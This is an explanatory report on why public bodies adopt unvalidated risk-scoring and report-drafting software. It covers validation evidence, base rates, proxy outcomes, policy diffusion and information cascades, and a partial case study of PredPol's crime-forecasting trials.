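# How unvalidated AI tools spread between public bodies, and what has slowed them

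## Public bodies, predictive tools and what validation means

Public bodies are organisations with their own legal powers and budgets, such as police forces, councils, county agencies and state departments. For more than two decades they have been buying software that scores people or places for risk, and more recently software that drafts their paperwork. Each body normally buys separately, but dozens or hundreds of them use the same few products. *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, traced one such product in the Netherlands. Over some twenty years, more than a hundred municipalities used the fraudescorekaart, a spreadsheet that scored benefit claimants for their risk of fraud. A high score often led to extra checks and unannounced home visits. The national employment agency had made the scorecard available across the country, although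 nobody outside had ever validated its calculations.

### Who decides, and about what

The United States alone has more than 90,000 local governments, according to *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a survey of the research. The survey identifies two pressures that make predictive tools attractive to them. First, money is short and much of it comes as grants with conditions, so they welcome products that promise more work from the same staff. Second, local officials make serious decisions that residents can trace to a single office, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, and a score looks like an objective basis for those decisions. Few local governments can build such tools, so they buy them from private suppliers.

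Policing in England and Wales has followed a similar pattern. According to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, chief officers have carried out most AI work to date with their forces' core funding, and they answer for it to locally elected commissioners. Worldwide adoption is harder to measure. Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues counted 262 uses of AI in 170 local governments and found that only 26 of those governments had published an AI policy by May 2023. Because they studied only governments that already used AI, their count doesn't show what share of all local governments use it.

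The tools fall into two kinds. A scoring tool takes records that a body already holds and returns a number or category, such as the chance that a child will enter foster care or that burglars will strike a given block next week. Staff then decide whom to investigate or where to patrol. A text-writing tool turns a recording or notes into prose, such as a draft police report or a summary of a social worker's visit. When the Home Affairs Committee opened its *New inquiry* (2026) into police technology on 25 November, it listed note taking and transcription among the ways forces already use AI.

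Testers can check a predictive score only once the predicted event has or hasn't happened, which may take years, but they can check an AI-drafted report the same day by comparing it with the recording and counting what the software left out or made up. That comparison is slow work for a person, though, and the errors are not equally serious, since a single missing "not" can matter more than twenty misspelt names.

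### Four kinds of evidence

Validation tests whether a tool's outputs are accurate, and fair across groups, on cases that were not used to build it. Separate cases are needed because a model can learn quirks of its training records and perform far better on them than on new ones. Buyers tend to confuse four kinds of evidence: the supplier's own accuracy figure, independent validation, local validation and impact evaluation.

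Suppliers' own performance figures cost the buyer nothing, but they are often missing. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete a fact sheet of 23 questions, some of them about performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed sheets for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Suppliers that did give a score typically described the test data only as internal or proprietary, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset. Several answered with a business claim instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. The form is voluntary, so suppliers that did not complete it are unlikely to be more forthcoming.

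Suppliers of text-writing tools may quote a benchmark score, which is the underlying model's result on a standard set of tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of benchmarks include realistic conditions, so a good score does not show how well the model will handle a muddled letter from a member of the public.

Independent validation is testing by someone with no stake in selling the tool or defending the decision to buy it. The tester needs the tool or its stored scores, and cases with known outcomes. Suppliers often withhold a tool's workings as trade secrets. Neither the supplier nor the buyer has much reason to pay for the test, which leaves universities, research funders, regulators and newsrooms. For example, hospitals were already widely using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection,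 when outside researchers tested it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

Independent testers may also confirm a supplier's headline figure and still find something wrong. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, and found much the same overall accuracy as its supplier had. But the errors were uneven, and Black defendants whom the tool misjudged were more likely to have been scored too high.

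Local validation tests a tool on the population and records of the body that will use it. A county can run the software over several years of closed cases and compare the scores with what happened, or run it for some months alongside normal work without showing staff the results. This mainly takes staff time, because someone has to extract and link the records. A local test is not always independent, since an analyst whose director has already signed the contract may carry it out, and a university's independent test in another state is not local. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on suppliers' figures, since developers usually build a model for a population or task unlike the buyer's. They also cite a sepsis warning system that worked at a second location, so performance sometimes carries over, but a buyer cannot know this in advance.

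Impact evaluation tests whether using a tool changes outcomes, compared with not using it. Accuracy alone does not show this, because outcomes also depend on how staff use the scores. In an employment pilot described by Liu and colleagues, organisers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials in child protection. In one American county, teams deciding which reported families to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random set of the reports, and worked as before on the others. The score rated the child's risk of removal into foster care within two years. In a sample of 4,681, children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although teams investigated the same share of reports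 overall. Teams with the tool shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but did not simply follow the score. The tool apparently freed their attention for other information, an effect nobody could have predicted from an accuracy figure.

A Princeton research centre funded the trial, which belongs to a wider research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead. The trial was therefore somewhat less independent than an outside evaluation would have been. Its findings on race are also weaker than its findings on injuries, since Black children made up only four percent of the sample. Few counties could repeat the trial alone, because it required withholding the tool from some cases, linking child-protection files to hospital records and finding enough families to detect a change in the rate of a rare event. A concurrent trial of a similar tool at another agency,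 which the pandemic disrupted, lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children.

### Why a result from one county does not travel

Suppose that a supplier's figures are honest and an independent tester has confirmed them. They can still mislead the next buyer, because of the base rate: the share of all cases in which the thing predicted really occurs. Testers usually report sensitivity, the share of real cases that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Staff who have to act on the flags need precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. The three are related as follows:

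precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms. For example, two counties with 1,000 cases each might use a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 20 |
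| Real cases flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Other cases flagged by mistake | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The tool is the same in each column, but six flags in seven are wrong in the county where the problem is rarer. To raise precision there to 47%, the supplier would have to increase specificity from 90% to about 98% without losing any sensitivity.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The tool classifies 89% of cases correctly in the first county and 90% in the second, where a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The denominator of the formula is the share of cases flagged, so readers can quickly check published results. For example, the sepsis model caught 33% of real cases and flagged 18% of patients. If 7% of patients had sepsis, about 13% of its alerts were right.

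The table is optimistic in holding sensitivity and specificity constant, since both can shift when a second county records its cases differently. A county can also flag only the highest scores, which normally improves precision but misses more real cases. Whether 14% is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. It may be enough to justify a second look at a file, but hardly an unannounced visit to someone's home.

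### Records of what officials looked for

These calculations assume that the tester knows which cases were real, but in policing, child welfare and benefits, usually nobody does. Developers therefore use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Arrests stand in for crime, child removals for abuse, and detected fraud for all fraud. Levy and colleagues give the example of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose screening tool originally predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether the child would enter foster care. Neighbours and professionals make the reports, and the agency and the courts decide on placements, so the tool was forecasting the behaviour of the community and of the agency itself. The people making reports disproportionately reported Black and biracial families.

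Proxies become circular once a tool's scores determine where inspectors look next. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, 5% of whom commit fraud. Inspectors check 400 claimants in the first and 100 in the second, and find 20 and 5 cases. The files now contain four times as many fraud cases for the first neighbourhood, so a model built on them will score its residents higher. Inspectors then concentrate their visits there and find more. *Automating Distrust*, published by Lighthouse Reports, quotes a Dutch data protection officer on this problem: "We will find fraud here because we have looked".

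Earlier decisions can also prevent an outcome from being observed. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can learn whether that defendant would have come to court, so the data on missed hearings cover only the people whom judges released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The fraud model will perform well when tested against the same files, even if the tester is independent and the files are local. Inspectors can partly address this by visiting a random sample of claimants, which in the example would reveal the same 5% in both neighbourhoods. A tester can also use an outcome that the agency does not control, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital admissions. They found that the foster-care score did help predict later harm to children, so an imperfect proxy can still be useful, but they studied only one tool in one county.

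### Who pays for the test

Few buyers have good reason to test a tool themselves, even though much depends on local conditions. Suppose a proper test costs £300,000 and would save each of 40 councils £30,000 in wasted work. Together they would save £1.2 million, four times the cost, but any council that paid for the test alone would be £270,000 worse off. Economists call the result of such a test a public good, because the other 39 councils can use it without paying.

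Carolin Ioramashvili, who studied evaluation among England's combined authorities (regional bodies, most of them led by a mayor), writes in What Works Growth's *Evaluation for the common good* that "everybody wants better evidence, but nobody wants to invest in it". Little funding is set aside for evaluation, so the money comes out of the budget for services. Politicians also worry about a published finding of no effect. Brookings' *Why Do State and Local School Agencies Underinvest in Evidence?*, an essay on American schools, describes the same fear among officials, who "often have more to lose than to gain from better evidence". If officials show that a tool they bought doesn't work, they document their own mistake.

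A test in one county can be useful to others even though not all its results apply elsewhere, so testing is still a public good that can be underprovided. Precision depends on the local base rate, but a formula with no evidence behind its weights is a defect wherever the formula is used, and so is a badly chosen proxy. Evidence of failure elsewhere can be enough to act on. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Targeted Evaluations Can Help Policymakers Set Priorities* (2018), Iowa's corrections department cut back a domestic violence programme after disappointing impact evaluations in other states, then hired a local university to test the replacement.

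One solution is for a national body to pay, as the British government is doing for the police. *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) announced a national centre in June with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out tools across the police forces of England and Wales. This removes the cost from each force, but does not by itself make the tests independent. The January plan for the centre, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, made one body responsible for development, evaluation and rollout.

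### When a tool's spread has slowed

The spread of a tool has slowed if fewer new public bodies adopt it, or existing users abandon it earlier, than one would otherwise expect. That expectation is hard to establish, because every product eventually runs out of likely buyers, and new contracts may fall after a critical report for that reason alone. It has to be estimated from the earlier pace of adoption, from similar bodies that the report did not reach, or from a comparable product that met no such obstacle, and none of these comparisons is an experiment. Criticism that arrives after nearly every likely buyer has signed can lead users to abandon the tool sooner but can prevent few new adoptions. A body that drops a product but keeps the same calculations under another name, as some Dutch municipalities did with the fraud scorecard, has not abandoned the tool.

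It is often unclear how many public bodies use a given tool. In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), a call for evidence from English councils, that central government had "limited information" on the subject. A national register of police AI is forthcoming, but the civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *England and Wales* that forces will apparently not have to complete it and that it may omit tools on commercial or security grounds. Most totals are therefore minimums, pieced together from contracts, press reports and freedom of information requests.

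## Why public bodies copy one another, and how copying spreads mistakes

A list of the public bodies that use a tool does not show why each one bought it. Forty counties might buy the same product because they had the same problem and each independently chose the same solution, or because each saw the others buy it. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy makes adoption by others more likely. Most of their evidence concerns laws and programmes rather than software, but it helps distinguish officials who learn from their neighbours from those who merely copy them.

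### Four reasons to follow a neighbour

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed antismoking rules through the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The rules restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. Shipan and Volden looked for four mechanisms:

- Learning: officials adopt a policy because they judge that it succeeded elsewhere.
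- Economic competition: officials weigh what their city would gain from its neighbours or lose to them, as when a council fears that smokers will drive to restaurants in the next town.
- Imitation: officials copy another city in order to resemble it, whatever the policy does. Shipan and Volden compare this to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.
- Coercion: a higher level of government pushes a city into a policy or stops it from acting.

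To tell these apart they used an event-history model, which estimates the chance that something happens in a given year to those it hasn't yet happened to. Each city appears in the data once a year for each type of rule until it adopts that rule, and then drops out. The model has this form:

log[h ÷ (1 − h)] = a + b₁(learning) + b₂(competition) + b₃(imitation) + b₄(state law) + b₅(state ban on local rules) + controls

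Here h is the chance that a city without the rule adopts it that year, and a varies from year to year. Each b is the effect of one mechanism on the log odds of adoption. The controls include population, income, education and the state's smoking rate. Without them, similar cities that adopted the rule independently would seem to be copying each other.

| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on a city's odds of adopting, tested separately |
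|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living where the rule already applies | Up 49% for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Economic competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | Down 33% for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state already has the rule | About three times as high |
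| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law, and whether state law bars local rules | Down 26% with a state law, down 94% with a bar |

These measures overlap, since governments can also learn from a larger neighbour's rule. When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one model, the imitation coefficient fell to less than half its earlier size, and a larger neighbour's rule raised the odds by about 58%. Imitation also faded quickly. Its coefficient fell by nearly half when they used the neighbour's position two years earlier, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

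Smaller cities imitated more and learned less than larger ones. In a city of 50,000 people, a larger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59%, against 34% in a city of 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million. The effect of learning grew with city size. Each extra percentage point of the state's population under a rule raised the odds by 3.2% in the smaller city and 4.7% in the larger. Shipan and Volden attribute these differences to the larger and more professional governments of big cities. They left out cities below 50,000, so their results cover only a small fraction of America's roughly 90,000 local governments, presumably the better-staffed ones.

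Shipan and Volden's learning measure counts how many people already live under a rule, which captures the opportunity to learn but not whether any official looked at the results. They defend it for antismoking rules because cities rarely repealed them and because health researchers had found that the rules could reduce smoking without costing restaurants income. They concede that if evidence of success were limited, it would be harder to tell what cities learn from each other. Evidence is limited in this way for untested predictive tools. A county that buys one after forty others may have learned that it works, or only that forty others bought it, and the model's coefficient would be the same either way. Shipan and Volden note that policymakers, too, may take wide adoption without later abandonment as a sign of success, but a tool can also survive because nobody has checked it.

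These mechanisms don't all apply equally well to software. Competition probably matters little, since a county that declines a child-protection score won't lose business to its neighbours. Coercion could matter more than the antismoking figures suggest. State antismoking laws mostly displaced local ones, but a higher government can also use money to get a policy adopted, as when the threat of losing federal highway funds led American states to lower speed limits and raise the drinking age. Software also has sellers, which antismoking ordinances did not, and a supplier has every reason to tell the next county who has already signed.

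### Borrowing that goes wrong

Diffusion studies look for patterns across hundreds of governments, while research on policy transfer examines how officials in one place deliberately use a policy, an institution or an idea from another. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, gave the field its standard definition and named three kinds of transfer that make failure more likely.

A transfer is uninformed when the borrower doesn't know enough about whether, and why, the policy works where it came from. It is incomplete when the borrower leaves out something the original success depended on. It is inappropriate when the two places differ so much that the same policy has different results. A county's adoption of another county's fraud score might have all three problems. The county might never ask for a validation study, buy the software without hiring the experienced reviewers who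 checked each flag in the first county, and have a far lower base rate of fraud.

Stone (2017), in *Understanding the transfer of policy failure*, illustrates the categories with the loans that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made in the late twentieth century on condition that governments privatised state industries. Privatisation relied on strong property rights and a developed legal system, which many borrowing countries lacked, and in many of them it led to rampant corruption.

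The political scientists Oliver James and Martin Lodge objected in 2003 that these labels come close to redescribing failure without explaining it. Once a policy has failed, one can always find some difference between the two places and call the transfer inappropriate, or find a missing part and call it incomplete. The objection is a good one, but it applies less to "uninformed", because a researcher can check whether a buyer saw any independent test before signing without knowing how the purchase turned out. Researchers can therefore use that label to predict failure. They can use "inappropriate" in this way only if someone says beforehand which local differences matter, such as the base rate or how caseworkers fill in their files.

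Stone argues that governments adapt and combine the policies they borrow, often from several places, rather than copying them intact. She prefers to call this translation and to treat error as part of how governments learn. Her account fits laws and institutions better than software, since two counties may run identical code with identical weights. But the counties do adapt the threshold for a flag and what staff do after one. These changes can turn a prompt to reread a file into a reason for a home visit.

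Governments also copy policies that have failed. Stone's example is performance-related pay for civil servants, which the United States government borrowed from business in 1978. Evaluators judged it largely unsuccessful there, yet governments in Europe, Australia and the United States went on adopting it. In the account she draws on, its advocates didn't need evidence that it worked, because they offered a ready-made solution when officials widely thought that staff appraisal was broken.

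Public bodies can also learn from one another what not to do, which the literature calls negative lesson-drawing. Stone cites Canadian policymakers who observed thirty years of strict American rules on endangered species and then favoured voluntary stewardship instead. But she finds few studies of such cases, partly because a decision not to copy rarely leaves any output to examine. She also reports a suggestion that many political systems overlook bad experience when it contradicts the prevailing doctrine. Buyers of predictive tools face a simpler version of the problem, because a supplier's customer list omits the counties that considered the product and turned it down.

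### How sensible decisions add up to a mistake

Copying can spread a mistake even when everyone reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a small model to prove this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their model describes individuals, but here counties can take their place.

Counties decide one after another whether to adopt a tool that has an even chance of working. Each county has some private evidence, such as an analyst's opinion after a demonstration, which is right with probability p. Each also sees earlier counties' decisions, but not their private evidence. If a county finds the evidence balanced, it tosses a coin. Suppose that p is 60% and the tool doesn't work.

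County A has nothing but its own evidence and follows it, so it wrongly adopts with probability 0.4.

County B can infer A's evidence from A's decision. If the two counties' evidence agrees, B makes the same choice as A. If it conflicts, it cancels out and B decides by coin toss. The chance that both adopt is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2) = 0.28. The chance that both reject is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2) = 0.48. The remaining 0.24 is the chance that one adopts and the other rejects.

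If A and B have both adopted, County C adopts too, even if its own evidence is unfavourable. A's decision shows that A's evidence was favourable. B's evidence probably was too, though B may have adopted because of the coin toss. Together, their decisions slightly outweigh C's own evidence. By Bayes' rule, C would put the chance that the tool works at 8 in 15, or 53%, so adopting is the rational choice.

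County D sees three adoptions, but it knows that C would have adopted regardless, so it learns nothing from C's decision. D is therefore in the same position as C and also adopts, as does every county after it. This is an information cascade. If A and B both reject the tool, a cascade of rejections follows. If A and B split, their evidence cancels out and C is in the same position as A was.

Since each fresh start has the same probabilities, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or 37%. For any p, the formula is:

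P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

A county deciding alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching the others has gained it almost nothing. If 43 bodies (the number of territorial police forces in England and Wales) pooled their evidence by judging separately and then voting, the majority would be wrong only about 9% of the time. The cascade wastes nearly all of that evidence, and it starts early. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten decisions is below 0.1%.

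The exact figure depends on how counties settle ties. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a county with balanced evidence follows its own evidence instead of tossing a coin. The next county can then learn more from its decision, and at 60% accuracy the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 31%. More accurate evidence also lowers the chance, but slowly. With coin tosses and evidence that is right 75% of the time, counties still end up in a wrong cascade about 19% of the time.

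The majority vote has its own weakness, because separate decisions add little unless they rest on separate tests. If all 43 forces rely on the accuracy figure in the same supplier's brochure, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and their vote is wrong exactly as often as the brochure is.

A well-regarded early adopter makes matters worse. In the 1992 model, if the body with the most accurate evidence goes first, all the others copy it, starting with the second. If the first body's evidence is slightly less accurate than the others', the second uses its own judgement, and every body from the third onwards is better off than if the first had been slightly more accurate. The result is exact only for this simplified model, as its inventors acknowledge, but it gives a reason to be wary when a large and respected police force is the first customer. Other bodies may rely on that force's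 judgement and never assess the tool themselves.

Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose A and B have adopted, and then someone publishes an unfavourable test that is only as accurate as one county's private evidence. The next county with unfavourable evidence of its own now has two pieces of evidence against the tool and rejects it. One modest public test can therefore end a run of hundreds of adoptions, because they rested on no more than about two pieces of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated occasional public tests over a sequence of 1,000 decisions, with evidence that was right 75% of the time. The chance of being in the correct cascade rose from 81% with no public tests to 86% with an average of one and 98% with an average of ten.

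Public information released after a cascade has begun helps everyone who decides later. But a vague report released before anyone has decided can sway the first decision enough that later bodies learn less from it, leaving some of them worse off than if nobody had published anything. An inconclusive pilot that the press reports as promising might have this effect.

Not all conformity is so fragile. Officials may follow others because a funder penalises those who don't, because neighbouring forces need compatible systems, or because managers protect their reputations by doing what other managers do. These motives can get stronger as more bodies join, and a critical study doesn't remove them. This suggests a rough way to tell why buyers are copying one another. Those who hesitate after a modest critical test were probably relying on each other's judgement, while those who go on signing contracts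 have other motives.

The basic model also leaves out experience, the simplest way to correct a mistake, because each body decides once and never finds out whether it was right. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a study of 84 growers in a New Mexico village, where a hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. A county with a fraud score has no such direct test of whether the score works, because its fraud files mostly reflect where inspectors have already looked.

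### What officials do with evidence

If public evidence can break a cascade, much depends on whether officials pay attention to it. Two sets of experiments give rather different answers.

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which gave them access to mayors. In one experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Each could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real trial. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36, though that value rests on assumptions about the lottery. Officials who learned a result generally moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter didn't change theirs.

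The officials gave more weight to larger studies, though less than a perfectly rational learner would have. They gave no more weight to studies from developing countries than to American ones. They may have had good reason to think early childhood programmes work much alike everywhere. But if officials treat accuracy figures for software the same way, a result from a very different county will persuade them as readily as one from a similar county.

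The other experiment tested whether information changes policy. Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were due at a convention, and invited a random selection to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32% among municipalities that were not invited. That implies a gain of about four points across all invited municipalities, including those that did not attend.

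This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, several trials had shown that they work, and a trusted organisation presented the findings to the mayors in person. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well. They also didn't test whether mayors abandon a policy when told that it fails, which is the more pressing question for predictive tools already in use.

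American cities are a harder test because they had evidence of their own. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. These were rigorous trials on the cities' own residents, which a county buying software almost never has. The cities adopted the new version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities still adopted the change 25% of the time when the trial's estimate was negative.

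Cities were more likely to adopt a change tested in a trial if it altered a letter or message they already sent. Such changes easily became part of the next year's routine, while new communications tended to lapse after the trial. A new mailing needs a budget, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, and concluded that the main cause was organisational inertia. Researchers and practitioners had both predicted that evidence would matter more than it did.

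The finding concerns letters, not software, and a city may have sound reasons to ignore a small effect. But it suggests that a critical evaluation may not be enough to get a tool withdrawn. If inertia decides what stays in use, a score built into the case-management system will tend to stay there, as the revised letters did. The finding also suggests that a test is most likely to matter before staff use the software every day.

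An agency can adopt a tool that its staff rarely use. Wesley Skogan and Susan Hartnett studied how police departments around Chicago took up a shared crime database, and found that adoption and actual use had separate causes. A count of adopters can therefore exaggerate a tool's reach, and the next buyer may be wrong to take it as a sign of satisfied users.

### When good policies spread

Copying isn't always a mistake. Governments that never borrowed from each other would have to discover everything for themselves. In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021), Shipan and Volden conclude that borrowing favours the better policy when officials have experiments they can observe, time to learn from them, and the right incentives and expertise to act on what they learn.

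Their opening example is the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. California was the first state to order its residents to stay at home. By 2 April 2020, about two weeks later, 38 states had statewide orders. Most experts thought the orders would help, but there was little evidence about how well they worked or what form they should take, and governors facing rising deaths had no time and little incentive to wait for more.

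Mask mandates spread more slowly. Only a few states had one in April, and Ohio quickly reversed its own after a public backlash. Over the following months, governors could compare states with and without mandates. One study estimated that mandates in fifteen states had prevented at least 230,000 cases by the middle of May. Several governors who had opposed mandates changed their minds, and by August most states had adopted one. Prominent Republicans had also begun to endorse masks, which made mandates politically easier for Republican governors. But the slower spread left time to gather evidence before most states acted.

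Predictive tools do poorly on all three conditions. Counties can see that a neighbour has bought a scoring tool, but they seldom see what happened to the families or claimants it flagged. Officials have little incentive to commission a test, and small governments, which were the most prone to imitate others in the antismoking study, have the least expertise. Governors could see the effect of a mask mandate in case counts within weeks, but the outcome that a score predicts may take years to appear, and by then neighbouring counties may have signed contracts for the same tool.

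## PredPol: crime forecasting software in American police departments

PredPol was software that forecast where and when crimes were likely to happen, so that police could patrol there first. Almost sixty American cities were using it by 2015, according to Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). Its inventors did not publish the results of their randomised trial until that year, so most of those cities had adopted it on much weaker evidence.

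### An earthquake model for burglary

According to The Markup's investigation *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol's software began when Bill Bratton, chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles, to look for research that could help fight crime. The lieutenant found Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who had modelled how ancient people settled the Tibetan plateau. Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler developed an algorithm with the department's burglary detectives. The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, gave more than $1.7 million for the underlying research. The LAPD's Foothill area began using the software in 2011, and the company was founded in 2012.

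One earthquake raises the chance of others nearby for a while. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because a street that thieves have just hit is more likely than usual to be hit again. PredPol divided a city into boxes of about 500 by 500 feet, roughly a city block, and estimated each box's risk:

expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × d)

Here μ is the box's background rate, d is the number of days since a past crime, θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose θ is 0.2, ω is 0.1, and a box normally has one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01. Just after a burglary, the expected rate triples to 0.03 a day. A week later it is about 0.02, and after a month it is nearly back to normal.

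Before each shift the software ranked all the boxes and marked the riskiest on a map, usually about 20 per police district. The company advised officers to "get in the box" whenever they had no calls to answer. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crime reports.

### Before-and-after figures

Early adopters' crime figures looked impressive. Property crime fell by 9% in the Los Angeles division that tested the algorithm and rose by 0.2% in the rest of the city. Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2015), reprinting part of a Forbes article, reported that burglaries fell by 11% and robberies by 27% in Santa Cruz's first year with the software. PredPol announced in a press release that car burglaries in Alhambra, California, had dropped by 21% and car thefts by 8%.

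Chance alone can produce changes of this size in a small city. If a city averages 100 car burglaries a year and they occur independently, the total will rise or fall by 14% or more from one year to the next about a third of the time. Police are also more likely to buy new software after a bad year, and the next year will probably be closer to average. And a company has no reason to issue a press release about a customer whose crime rate rose.

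Few police chiefs seem to have minded. Atlanta, another early pilot site, started using the software in July 2013. Its chief, George Turner, told Forbes, "I'm not really concerned about the formulas."

### The 2015 field study

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, reported a much better test. It covered a total of 510 days across three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map patrols received for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds.

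To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers also counted crimes in boxes that no officer had been sent to, in one of the Los Angeles divisions and two districts of Kent, England.

| Area | Share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes | Share inside the analyst's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

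The algorithm was clearly better than the analysts, and it saved them between an hour and a half and four hours of work a day. But in Los Angeles the analysts were an easy benchmark. In Southwest, a plain map of the previous seven days' crimes would have predicted 2.9% of crimes, more than the analyst did. Mohler and colleagues gave no such figure for a map of the whole previous year. That is the obvious comparison, since on average 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% a month later.

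The table shows how many crimes fell inside the boxes, but a patrol officer would want to know how many boxes had a crime. In Southwest, the algorithm marked 40 boxes a day for 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them, so about one box in a hundred had a crime.

Readers have often misunderstood the study's best-known result, a 7.4% fall in crime. Mohler and colleagues estimated how daily crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes. Each 1,000 minutes in the algorithm's boxes was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58. The 7.4% therefore compares average patrol levels with no patrols in the boxes. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was 0.47 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

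That does not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. The two estimates differ by 0.51 crimes, and their published standard errors imply a margin of about 1.3 either way, so the difference could easily be chance. The time officers spent in the boxes was also not randomly assigned. They went when they were free, which is more often on quiet days, so some of the link between patrols and low crime may exist because low crime left more time for patrols. The simplest comparison is between crime totals on days with each map. In Foothill, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days when officers had the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days when they had the analyst's. This comparison is hardly evidence of a benefit, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

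The test was also not independent. Mohler and Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, and three other authors sat on its board of advisors. The remaining two worked for the LAPD and Kent Police. The paper disclosed the company ties, and the random draw limited how much those ties could have affected the results.

Two American clearinghouses, which rate research for police and policymakers, later endorsed the study. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* lists it as "Very Rigorous; Effective". CrimeSolutions, run by the US Justice Department, rates the method "Promising" based on this study alone, and wrongly presents the 7.4% as the advantage over analysts' patrols. That profile dates from after the LAPD dropped the software, so it cannot explain the early sales, but it would mislead a department that consulted it today about what the trial found.

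### What carried it from city to city

PredPol's early customers included Santa Cruz, Seattle, several small Californian cities and Kent Police. The company relied on press coverage for much of its marketing. Zach Friend, who ran its media strategy, told an interviewer that the product "kind of sounds like fiction, but it's more like science fact", according to e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*. The company's press releases quoted satisfied officers, including Santa Cruz's deputy chief.

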